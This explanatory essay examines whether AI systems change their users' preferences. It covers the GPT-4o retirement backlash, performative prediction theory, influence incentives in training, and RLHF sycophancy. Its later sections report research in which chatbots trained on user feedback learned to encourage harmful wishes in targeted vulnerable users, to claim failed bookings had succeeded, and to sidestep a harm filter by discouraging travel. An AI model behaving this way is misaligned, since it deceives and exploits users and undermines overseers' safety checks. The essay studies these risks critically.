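Some users wrote about GPT-4o as they might about a friend. One, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, said it had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest and found signs of emotional attachment in 402 (27%). Some of the other posts came from people who had built their work around the model and lost it without warning, or who objected to losing the choice of model.

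A larger analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), found a similar mixture. About 30% of the posts it could classify were about people's experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI, and nearly 10% were about users' rights and how companies should govern AI. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found that reactions differed greatly between Japanese and English posts, and that some groups turned to expressing loss much faster than others.

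The case shows that some people strongly wanted one particular model and would not readily accept its replacement. Nobody could have wanted GPT-4o before it existed, but some of these people could have wanted a patient listener for years and found one in GPT-4o. A business user whose instructions no longer worked may have had only the long-standing wish to get her work done without starting again. The posts don't show what these people wanted before they used GPT-4o, so they can't show that the model changed what they wanted.

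We can't tell from posts how common the attachment was either, because people who didn't mind the change had little reason to write. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure probably understates demand, since only paying users could select the model after August. The remaining users still cared about it. During a live interview with Altman that month, the host said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in (Fortune, 2026).

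OpenAI's explanation fits more than one kind of change. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model partly because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model. Users who need time to move their work may be content after switching, while users who miss a companion may not be, so a notice period would help the first group more.

### Which results show changed wants

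Kirk and colleagues' trial provides the best evidence that AI use can change what people want. After a month, people who had used a friendly chatbot were more interested in AI companionship than people who had used a reserved one, and sadder when the conversations ended. The effects were modest, and some of them may reflect changes in what people believed rather than in what they wanted. The shift in policy priorities among people who newly switched to the algorithm on X may also be a change in wants. Neither experiment gave its groups the same information before asking what they wanted.

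The other experiments are weaker evidence that AI use changes what people want. Zhao and colleagues found that people behaved differently and felt a little less lonely when they couldn't use AI, but did not establish that people wanted AI less afterwards. The YouTube experiments changed what people watched by changing which videos they were offered, so what people wanted may not have changed. Yakura and colleagues found a change in language, which could be a habit that speakers neither noticed nor cared about. The protest over GPT-4o is evidence that people had strong wants, but not that the model created them.

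## Retraining a system on people it has already changed

After a month with a friendly chatbot, the people in Kirk and colleagues' trial were more interested in AI companionship. A developer who then retrained the chatbot on their ratings would be fitting it to tastes it had helped to form. Each new version might shift those tastes again. Researchers can use *performative prediction*, the study of predictions that influence what they predict, to work out whether this process stabilizes, and where.

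The problem is older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts invalidate themselves, because people act on them and change the outcome. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true if small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in how people respond. Suppose a forecast that 40% will vote for a candidate leads 46% to do so, and a forecast of 60% leads to 54%. Under that condition, some forecast between 40% and 60% must match the result. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount this history in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the later work in machine learning.

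### The distribution map

Developers usually assume that their data come from a fixed source, and they look for the model with the smallest *loss*, a number that measures how far its predictions are from what happened. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) instead makes the data depend on the model. A *distribution map* assigns to each possible model the data that people would produce if a developer deployed it. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely. A strict model and a lenient one would therefore produce different patterns of default.

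A developer retrains a model by collecting the data people produce under the deployed model, finding the model with the smallest loss on those data, and deploying it next. A model has *performative stability* if retraining returns the same model, because it is already the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. It has *performative optimality* if no other model, once deployed, would have a smaller loss on the data people produced in response to it. The developer can check stability with data she already has, but to check optimality she would have to know how people would respond to models she has never deployed.

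### A growing taste for flattery

Suppose a developer can set how much an assistant flatters its users, starting from level 0. Users who get no flattery want level 1. Each level they receive raises the level they want by 0.5, so users who receive level f want level 1 + 0.5f. The loss is the squared difference between the level users get and the level they want, so the best fit to any batch of data is the average level users want.

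The developer starts the assistant at level 0 and finds that users want level 1, so she retrains it to level 1. Users now want 1.5, and after the next retraining they want 1.75. Each retraining halves the remaining distance to 2. At level 2, users want 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so retraining changes nothing.

If each level of flattery raises users' taste for it by 1.2 levels instead of 0.5, retraining gives levels of 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and the steps keep growing. The developer never catches up, because each increase in flattery raises demand for it by a larger amount.

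In the original example, the assistant at level 2 fits its users as well as any model can, yet they want twice as much flattery as they did at the start. Level 2 is also the performative optimum, because the loss there is zero. At level 1, users would want 1.5 and the loss would be 0.25. Neither stability nor optimality measures whether the change was good for users, because both compare the assistant only with what users want after it has influenced them. The arithmetic would be the same if users had instead come to want well-sourced answers, a change many people would welcome.

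### The convergence condition

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

ε < γ / β

The symbol ε (epsilon) is the *sensitivity* of the distribution map, the most the data can move for each unit of change in the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement as the smallest average distance the data points would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other.

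The other two symbols describe the loss function. Its *strong convexity*, γ (gamma), is its minimum upward curvature. When γ is high, the loss rises steeply away from the best model, so a small change in the data can't move the best model far. Its *smoothness*, β (beta), limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes. A high β allows small changes in the data to move the best model a long way. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this number is below 1.

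For the squared loss in the flattery example, γ and β are both 2, so sensitivity has to be below 1. A sensitivity of 0.5 satisfies the condition and 1.2 does not.

Retraining can fail if the loss lacks either property or if people respond too strongly. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 when the model predicts less than one half, and 0 otherwise. No stable model exists, and retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. Outcomes can jump like this when institutions act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, where students' chances of graduating jump at the cutoff on a predicted risk score.

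We can't tell from the theorem whether real people respond weakly enough. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records but used a formula to simulate how loan applicants would respond.

### Learning and steering

Stable and optimal models can differ when some outcomes remain unpredictable. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time when the prediction is 50%, and 0.1 percentage points more often for each point the prediction rises above that. The stable model predicts a 72.2% chance of heads, which is how often heads then comes up. The optimal model predicts 75%, although heads then comes up only 72.5% of the time. Its average squared loss is slightly lower, at 0.2000 instead of 0.2006, because the higher prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

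Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, which reduces loss by fitting the model to people as they are, from *steering*, which reduces it by changing people. Suppose users differ in how much flattery they want, and each extra level of flattery reduces the variance of their tastes by 0.1. The stable level is still 2, because the best fit is the average taste. The optimal level rises to 2.2, because more flattery makes users more alike. Ordinary retraining stops at 2 because it treats the latest data as given, but a developer who minimised the loss after deployment would choose 2.2.

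Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models are close when sensitivity is low and the loss function is sharply curved. Without such conditions, the two models can be far apart. Farina and Perdomo cite examples in which a stable model has the highest possible loss after deployment.

### Stability when influence is strong

Farina and Perdomo removed the limit on sensitivity. Their result applies to *no-regret* algorithms. *Regret* is the total loss of the models a developer deployed, minus the total loss of the best single model she could have used throughout, judged on the same data. An algorithm is no-regret if, whatever data arrive, its average regret per round shrinks to zero or below. Gradient descent, which improves a model in small steps, is no-regret if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and the steps are suitably sized. Developers train large neural networks with versions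 of gradient descent, but the loss of those networks is not convex, so this guarantee doesn't carry over directly.

The theorem holds however people respond, as long as the loss has an upper limit and the algorithm always picks the same model given the same data. The stable result is a random mixture of all the models deployed so far, and the latest model may not be stable on its own. In the example that alternates between 0 and 1, a developer who retrains on all past data instead of the latest batch ends up with predictions close to one half. About half the outcomes are then 1 and half are 0, and no fixed prediction would do better on them.

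Farina and Perdomo suggest that their result explains why common training methods don't cause runaway feedback loops. But a stable outcome can still be bad for users. In the flattery example with a sensitivity of 1.2, one way to limit the loss is to cap flattery at level 10. Retraining then raises flattery to 10 and keeps it there, although users now want 13. This counts as stable because 10 is the closest the assistant can get to 13 under the cap.

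The definition of regret has a similar weakness because it evaluates the alternative model on data from people the deployed models have already influenced. A level-1 assistant would do badly with users who now want level 13, but those users might have been content with it if they had used it from the start. Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to data that depend on every model deployed so far, but the comparison still has this problem.

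### What retraining settles on

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) examines where retraining leads when a model's influence is strong. Hardt assumes that people's average response is the sum of a *stable signal* that the model doesn't affect, such as the quality of a video, and the model's prediction multiplied by a feedback strength. The flattery example has this form, with a signal of 1 and a strength of 0.5. The stable point is the signal divided by one minus the strength, which in this example is 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2.

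When the strength is above 1, Hardt adds a penalty for large predictions, which developers call *regularisation*. With a strength of 1.2 and a penalty weight of 1, each retraining gives users half the flattery they want, which stops the level from climbing without limit. The level goes from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.98 and approaches 1.25, at which point users want 2.5.

Hardt's main result is that the ranking of options by the stable signal survives even strong feedback, although the sizes of the predictions don't. If a click depends 90% on where a platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, repeated retraining still ends up ranking items by quality. Each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so removing 90% of the initial error would take about 22 rounds.

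This result holds only when feedback is equally strong for every option. Hardt also gives formulas for unequal feedback, which can reverse the ranking. Suppose users' own signal is 3 for accuracy and 1 for flattery. The assistant has no effect on their taste for accuracy, but the feedback strength for flattery is 0.8. Without a penalty, retraining settles on 3 for accuracy and 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 for flattery, so flattery ranks first because people's taste for it is easier to change. A penalty weight of 1 lowers the values to 1.5 and 0.83 and puts accuracy first again, so the developer's choice of penalty decides which quality the assistant favours.

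A stable signal also may not reflect what people need. If users already liked flattery before they used the assistant, the signal will include that preference.

Under Hardt's assumptions, a developer can calculate the feedback strength from two retrainings. If the level went from 0 to 1 and then to 1.5, she divides the second change by the first and gets 0.5. But this works only if nothing else changes users' tastes. If a rival product raises everyone's taste by 0.25 between the two retrainings, she sees 0, 1 and 1.75, and wrongly concludes that the strength is 0.75.

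### Outside influences and fixed data

*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) allows for such outside changes by treating the data as a mixture of one part that responds to the model and another that doesn't. The larger the unaffected part, the more strongly the rest can respond without preventing convergence. Suppose half of the ratings come from people whom the assistant doesn't influence and who always want level 1. A sensitivity of 1.2 in the other half then becomes 0.6 overall, and retraining settles at 2.5. At that level, the influenced users want 4 and the others want 1, so the assistant suits neither group.

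The stable point also moves when outside tastes change. If the uninfluenced users come to want level 2, the stable point rises from 2.5 to 3.75. Lee and Zrnic show that retraining can follow the stable point closely if outside conditions change slowly, but may lag far behind if they change fast.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users whose current tastes depend partly on their earlier ones. In the main experiment, an image generator produces pictures, a simulated user picks favourites, and the researchers retrain the generator on those picks. The user's taste then shifts towards the generator's average output. When the user initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of pictures showing aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the user initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead.

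The researchers prevented this by taking 90% of each training batch from a fixed set of real photographs, which served as Hardt's stable signal. All ten kinds of picture then stayed about equally common. Their theorem doesn't explain this result, because its formula guarantees a single outcome at these settings only if the user's picks make up less than one ten-billionth of the training data. Wei and colleagues note that the formula assumes the worst case.

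The experiment is weak evidence about the effect of changing tastes. One kind of picture still took over when the researchers varied how fast the user's taste drifted, so repeated selection of favourites could have caused most of the takeover by itself. The users were also simulated, so the study can't show how fast real people's tastes change.

### What the basic model leaves out

In the basic form of the distribution map, the same model always produces the same data, whatever people used before. But Kirk and colleagues' participants found the same friendly chatbot less engaging at the twentieth session than at the first.

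Without memory, every change is also reversible. If the developer in the flattery example went back to level 0, users would immediately want level 1 again. Real tastes may not recover so easily. Gauthier and colleagues found that turning on X's algorithm changed some users' opinions, but turning it off for others had no detectable effect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe extensions with memory, including some in which the data respond gradually to each new model. In a gradual version of the flattery example, users' taste would still return to level 1, but more slowly. If their taste for flattery could rise but never fall, they would keep wanting level 2.

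The model also describes a population without following the people in it. Suppose users who dislike flattery cancel their subscriptions and people who enjoy it replace them. The ratings could look exactly as they would if everyone had stayed and come to like flattery, and retraining would proceed the same way, even though nobody's wants had changed. To tell the two cases apart, a developer has to follow the same people over time, as Chen and colleagues did with voters on Chatbot Arena.

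Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that their framework also doesn't capture what the philosopher Ian Hacking called the looping effect, in which classifying people changes the categories themselves. After a year with an assistant, users may mean something different when they call a reply "helpful". A helpfulness score of 80 in December would then not measure the same thing as a score of 80 in January.

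In this model, a system can change people without intending to. In the flattery example, the developer only fits the assistant to the latest data, but as a side effect, users' taste for flattery doubles. Whether training can also reward a system for influencing its users is a separate question.

### How to estimate sensitivity in real users

For real users, sensitivity would be how much more flattery they come to want when the assistant becomes one level more flattering. Developers may not be able to measure this from ordinary usage records, because an assistant that adapts to its users will give the most flattery to people who already liked being flattered. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a developer can separate cause from effect if the system chooses some of its outputs at random and records them.

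A developer could randomly assign users to flattery levels 1, 2 and 3 for a month, then ask everyone to choose from the same set of unlabelled replies, which would cover many levels of flattery. If the three groups preferred levels 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 on average, each additional level of flattery would have raised the preferred level by 0.3. If that rate held at every level, retraining with squared loss would settle at about 1.3. But sensitivity is the largest response per unit of change in the model, so a test of three levels can only show that it is at least 0.3. Users might respond much more strongly at level 5.

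Kirk and colleagues' trial came close to this design. Its friendly and reserved chatbots were on average 1.5 units apart on the researchers' friendliness scale, and interest in AI companionship differed by 5.8 points between the two groups, or about 4 points per unit of friendliness. We can't compare this with the convergence condition, because interest in companionship and friendliness are on different scales. For that, the researchers would have needed to ask each group how friendly a chatbot it now preferred.

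A single rate would also oversimplify their results. Appeal and attachment both peaked at moderate friendliness, so more friendliness could raise or lower them depending on the starting point. The measures also moved in different directions over time, as friendly chatbots became less engaging but sadness at parting rose.

Researchers have had more success measuring how far platforms can change people's behaviour. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change in people's data that any action open to the firm could cause, so a study of a single action gives a minimum. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an advert from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, an increase of 21% over the second position's average. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also report a browser-extension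 experiment in which consistently ranking the top search result lower changed its traffic by up to 66%.

These are changes in clicks, and people may click whatever is at the top without wanting anything new. For an assistant, the choice between unlabelled replies is a better measure, and the developer could repeat that test after users have spent several weeks without the assistant to see whether the effect lasts. She would also have to keep the groups from influencing each other. If clerks in one office used assistants with different levels of flattery, they might pick up tastes from their colleagues' emails, so she should give everyone in an office the same level.

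## When training rewards a system for changing its users

In the flattery example, the change in users' tastes was a side effect, because training did not reward the assistant for it. Under other training methods, an assistant can score higher because its users have changed. Training then favours behaviour that changes them, and a more effective training method would change them more.

We can tell these cases apart by asking what the score would have been if the users had stayed the same. Suppose the boiler company's clerks send 80% of the assistant's warm drafts without edits in December. If they would also have sent 80% with the tastes they had in January, the change in taste added nothing to the score. If they would have sent only 60%, the other 20 points came from the change. Even then, training rewards the assistant for changing the clerks only if it gives the drafts that shifted their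 tastes some credit for the approval that came months later.

### A model of people whose preferences change

Researchers often describe a system that acts step by step as a *Markov decision process*. The process has a set of states the world can be in (S), a set of actions (A), a transition function (T) that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function (R) that scores every step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the *horizon*. When the reward function represents what a person wants, this model assumes that her wants never change.

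Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped that assumption. (The lead author is Micah Carroll, not the John Carroll of the task-artifact cycle.) Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* has five parts:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

The new part, Θ (capital theta), is the set of mental states the person could be in. Each mental state θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same step can score well in one mental state and badly in another. The transition function becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a, taken in state s with a person in mental state θ, leads to state s′ and mental state θ′. The system's actions can therefore change the person as well as the rest of its environment.

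A mental state here includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods for inferring preferences from feedback can't fully separate the three. A change in a person's reward function may therefore mean only that she has learned something, or that she has just eaten breakfast and is no longer hungry.

Since the person's scores can change along the way, the developer has to decide which version of her scores each step. One option is *real-time reward*, in which she scores each step as she is at that moment:

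total = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over every step t up to the horizon

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems come close to following this rule when developers train them to maximise clicks over many steps, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment.

### The inaction baseline and the influence incentive

People's preferences also change without any help from a machine, so a definition of influence needs something to compare with. Carroll and colleagues use the *inaction baseline*, which is how a person's preferences would have developed had the system done nothing. They write π for the system's policy and π_noop for the policy of never acting. The system influences the person if

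P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π_noop)

A system influences a user if it makes some sequence of the user's mental states more or less likely than it would otherwise be. If the boiler company's manager would have come to like warm emails anyway, because her bank writes them, her new taste does not count as the assistant's influence.

A training objective creates an *influence incentive* when every policy that scores highest on it changes the person's preferences in this sense. If any of those policies left those preferences to develop on their own, the system could reach the top score without influencing anyone.

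The baseline can be hard to specify. A news recommender that does nothing might show an empty page, the newest stories or the most popular ones, and each would affect readers differently. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. The boiler company would have to decide whether inaction means no drafts or drafts in the firm's old style.

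The definition also covers side effects. Suppose a developer rewards a system purely for acting unpredictably, and unpredictable behaviour happens to make users anxious. Every optimal policy then changes the users, so there is an influence incentive, even though the system is not rewarded for their anxiety. Carroll and colleagues chose this broad definition because they doubted that accidental influence is generally harmless. Tom Everitt and others had earlier used a narrower test, based on whether the system could do better if it could set the person's preferences directly. This is closer to testing whether training rewards the change itself.

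### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing turns him back. The original Bob rates being left alone at 10 points and conspiracy content at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates being left alone at −100 and the content at 100.

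The first conspiracy theory costs the system 100 points, because the original Bob scores it. Every later one earns 100.

| Steps | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influencing Bob increases the reward when the horizon is three steps or longer. The gain comes entirely from changing his preferences, since three conspiracy theories would have scored −300 under his original ones.

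The same scores can describe influence that many people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues also imagine Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone when an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges while she is tired but wants them once she has exercised. If her scores match Bob's, the system has the same incentive to influence her, so an influence incentive is not necessarily harmful. We need to know more than the scores to judge whether the system should act on that incentive.

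The calculation also assumes that 100 points from the new Bob make up for −100 from the old one. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person initially gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. After being influenced, she gives 25 for being left alone and 20 for more influence. She prefers to be left alone both before and after. But over two steps, leaving her alone earns 10 points, while influencing her once and then leaving her alone earns 25, because the influence raises both of her scores by 20. An assistant could likewise raise its approval by making clerks easier to please, even if they still rank its drafts in the same order.

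### Why changing the horizon does not remove the incentive

The pattern in Bob's scores holds more generally. Carroll and colleagues proved a theorem about a person with two possible sets of preferences, where a particular action permanently switches her from the first to the second. The theorem assumes a finite number of possible states and no randomness. If the system can earn a higher long-run average score per step after changing her than it ever could without changing her, then over a long enough horizon, every policy that is best by real-time reward changes her.

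This is because the system loses points for the change once but benefits from it at every later step. If changing someone loses the system 1,000 points and raises its average score by only one point per step, the total gain exceeds the loss after a little over 1,000 steps. Bob doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because he changes back when the system does nothing, but the arithmetic is similar.

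An obvious remedy is to shorten the horizon. With a horizon of two steps, the system has no incentive to change Bob. A short horizon also prevents the system from learning any influence that takes many steps, such as slowly winning someone's trust.

But some actions that influence users earn reward immediately. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a misleading headline gets a high score from a trusting reader and leaves her disillusioned. Suppose she gives 3 points for clickbait and 2 for ordinary news, and after being misled she gives 0 for whatever comes next. A system that maximizes only the next score chooses clickbait. A system that maximizes the total over two steps starts with news, because that earns at least 4 points, while starting with clickbait earns 3. If the system can predict when the session will end, it saves the clickbait for the last step, when there are no later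 scores to lose.

The reader's disillusionment is a side effect, because the short-sighted system earns points for her click and gains nothing from her loss of trust. Bob's conversion, by contrast, earns the later points. A longer horizon therefore discourages clickbait but strengthens the incentive to convert people like Bob. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues warn that these might also let a recommender learn how to make its users addicted.

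Developers may not know what horizon their system has. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, but it chose the video that it predicted would lead to the most watching over the whole session. That prediction depends on what the recommender does later in the session. As developers retrain such a system on its own results, each version's predictions reflect how the previous version behaved. Carroll and colleagues show that with accurate enough predictions and a stable audience, this process eventually produces the same policy as training that explicitly plans ahead. Real recommenders don't fully meet either condition, so it is unclear how close they come to that policy.

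### Incentives that a training method can hide

The theorem describes the best possible policy, which a real training method may never find. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had already studied this gap in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. In their terms, an incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve a system's score. It is *revealed* if the training method would lead a capable enough system to learn that behaviour, and *hidden* if not. A system *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. A system may therefore be harmless only because its training method hides an incentive, and changing the method may reveal it.

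Krueger and colleagues built small tests to find out when this happens. In one, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. They trained the program to maximise only the current round's score, so it should never cooperate. If it does, training has rewarded it for improving its future conditions.

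Programs passed the test under ordinary training. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, even though each learned only from the current round. Copies that had cooperated earlier had higher scores at selection, so more of them survived.

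A supplier could do the same thing by accident. Suppose the boiler company's supplier tries 20 versions of its assistant in 20 offices and after three months keeps those with the highest approval. The supplier trained each version only to please a clerk with the next draft, but a version that has made its clerks easier to please is more likely to be kept.

Selection isn't always necessary. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It seldom changed its choice, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too and was receiving the point for that earlier choice. Its estimates attributed the point to the current choice instead.

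They then simulated a news site where showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw visited less often. With population-based training, the recommender predicted clicks more accurately, and readers' interests changed faster and further. Interests also changed under ordinary training, so part of the change was a side effect built into the simulation. But among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those from population-based training changed readers' interests more than equally accurate ones from ordinary training. This suggests that selection had favoured recommenders that made readers more predictable.

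Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that what one program did benefited whichever program came next. The fix largely worked in the small tests but not on the simulated news site.

### Language models trained on simulated users

The programs in those tests were tiny. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead studied conversational language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to behave safely, and retrained it over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

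In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful wish, such as using drugs, and gave high ratings to replies that supported it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot began to encourage such wishes. In another, users asked a chatbot to book a trip, but its booking tool always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

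Most real users would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging their drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with only a minority of exploitable users, whose background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of all users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Other differences in the background text were enough for it to target these users, even without a description that called them gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not distinguish this chatbot from the original model.

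The obvious safeguards helped only in part. Adding ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting but made the chatbot look better on standard tests. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

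Most of these results are evidence that training can reward a model for exploiting people, which is different from rewarding it for changing what they want. The therapy users wanted encouragement before the chatbot said anything, and each conversation had only one reply to rate. The travellers came to believe something false, but they had wanted a ticket from the start.

A third setting comes closer. Simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot advised them. The researchers programmed these users to enjoy it if they went ahead, and then to give higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Their later approval thus depended on what the earlier advice had led them to do. But Williams and colleagues call the arrangement unrealistic, and a good mood for the rest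 of a conversation is not a lasting change in preferences.

The experiments also included conversations of up to ten steps, where influencing users should in theory earn more reward. Harm did not clearly increase, but training had become unstable, so we can't tell from this whether longer horizons are safe. No real users took part in any of the experiments.

### How training amplifies sycophancy

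In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because the new version flattered users and too readily endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting such behaviour.

The episode shows that approval feedback can make a widely used assistant more flattering. But users may already have liked flattery, and a version that lasted only days gives little evidence about whether their preferences changed.

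*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that training can increase sycophancy even if users never change. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an assistant to give answers that a preference model scores highly. In an idealised version of the method, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the preference model's score for that answer and β is how hard the developer pushes for high scores. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

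Suppose a user states something false, and the untrained assistant would agree 40% of the time. If the preference model scores agreement one point higher than correction, training with β = 1 raises the rate of agreement to 64%, and β = 2 raises it to 83%. If the assistant would never have agreed, training leaves the probability at zero, because it only multiplies it. The risk is therefore greatest when the untrained assistant sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects the user.

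Shapira and colleagues trace the extra reward for agreement to the people who compare answers. If they tend to favour replies that share the user's view, the preference model learns to do so too. In their experiments, preference models commonly scored agreement above correction, and this gap predicted which way training would shift the assistant. They also derive a penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising while changing the trained assistant as little as possible.

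In this analysis, the preference model's scores are fixed from the start, so sycophancy can arise just because raters already like agreement. Sycophancy by itself therefore isn't evidence that training has rewarded an assistant for changing anyone.

### What Claude's users approved of

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of a deployed system. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For instance, Claude might confirm a conspiracy theory, declare someone's partner "toxic", or write a message to a partner that the user sends word for word. Another copy of Claude rated the conversations, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ratings.

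According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting beliefs, 1 in 2,100 of distorting value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 of distorting actions. Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each type.

The researchers also looked at a separate set of conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three types of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. But when users appeared to have acted on a distorted value judgement or sent a message that wasn't really theirs, the share was below average, and some of these users regretted it at once. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave favourable ratings.

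These patterns resemble the cases of the clickbait reader and Bob. Someone who regrets sending a message the assistant wrote gives a lower rating once she sees the result, so training on later ratings could discourage an assistant from writing such messages. But a person who now believes a conspiracy theory may keep approving, in which case later ratings would reward the assistant for having convinced him. The comparison is loose because the researchers compared different conversations rather than following the same people over time.

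The rated conversations are also an unusual sample, because people tend to rate conversations that are especially good or bad. Risky conversations became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but Anthropic could not tell whether this was because Claude's behaviour, its users or their reasons for rating conversations had changed.

User approval matters most if it affects training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with the greater risk of distortion. A chatbot trained with this model could therefore become more likely to give such answers, but the study did not show that this had happened to Claude.

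### Three objections

Many of the people who rate answers are paid annotators, not the users whose preferences might change. Carroll and colleagues point out that training then directly rewards the system for influencing the annotator. Williams and colleagues add that the assistant usually knows nothing about the individual annotator, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. If a user's tastes change over six months, the annotators' ratings won't reflect the change.

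This objection is strong against the claim that standard training rewards lasting changes in users, but weaker against the risk that training causes such changes as a side effect. An answer that annotators rate highly because it sounds authoritative may also persuade users. The objection doesn't apply when a company trains on its own users' ratings, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

A second objection is that much training no longer depends on human approval. Developers reward a model for code that passes its tests or a proof that a checker accepts, and changes in a user's taste can't affect either result. They also generate training examples from written principles. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this shift but say human feedback still plays a central part. And even if a company trained its models without any ratings, it might choose which version to release based on how much people use each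 one. Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest that such a choice can bring back the incentive to change users.

The third objection is that people may approve of these conversations because they want someone else to decide. Anthropic found that users actively asked Claude what to do, whether they were in the wrong and what to write, and usually accepted the answer. Sharma and colleagues allow that high approval could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and they do not treat all deference as harmful. A person who hates writing difficult messages may be glad to hand the job over and still be glad a year later. If so, an assistant that refused to write them would be ignoring what she wants.

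Users' low ratings after sending messages suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, since some people approved of a draft and then regretted using it. But regretting one message doesn't show that someone would rather have written all their messages themselves. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people again months later, when they know how things turned out.

### The link that nobody has observed

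Researchers have observed parts of the process separately. Kirk and colleagues' trial showed that a friendly chatbot can increase people's interest in AI companionship, but the researchers, rather than training, determined how friendly it was. OpenAI's update showed that training on approval can make an assistant more flattering, but OpenAI did not report whether users' tastes changed as a result. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, training rewarded a model for what its advice led people to do, but the people were simulated.

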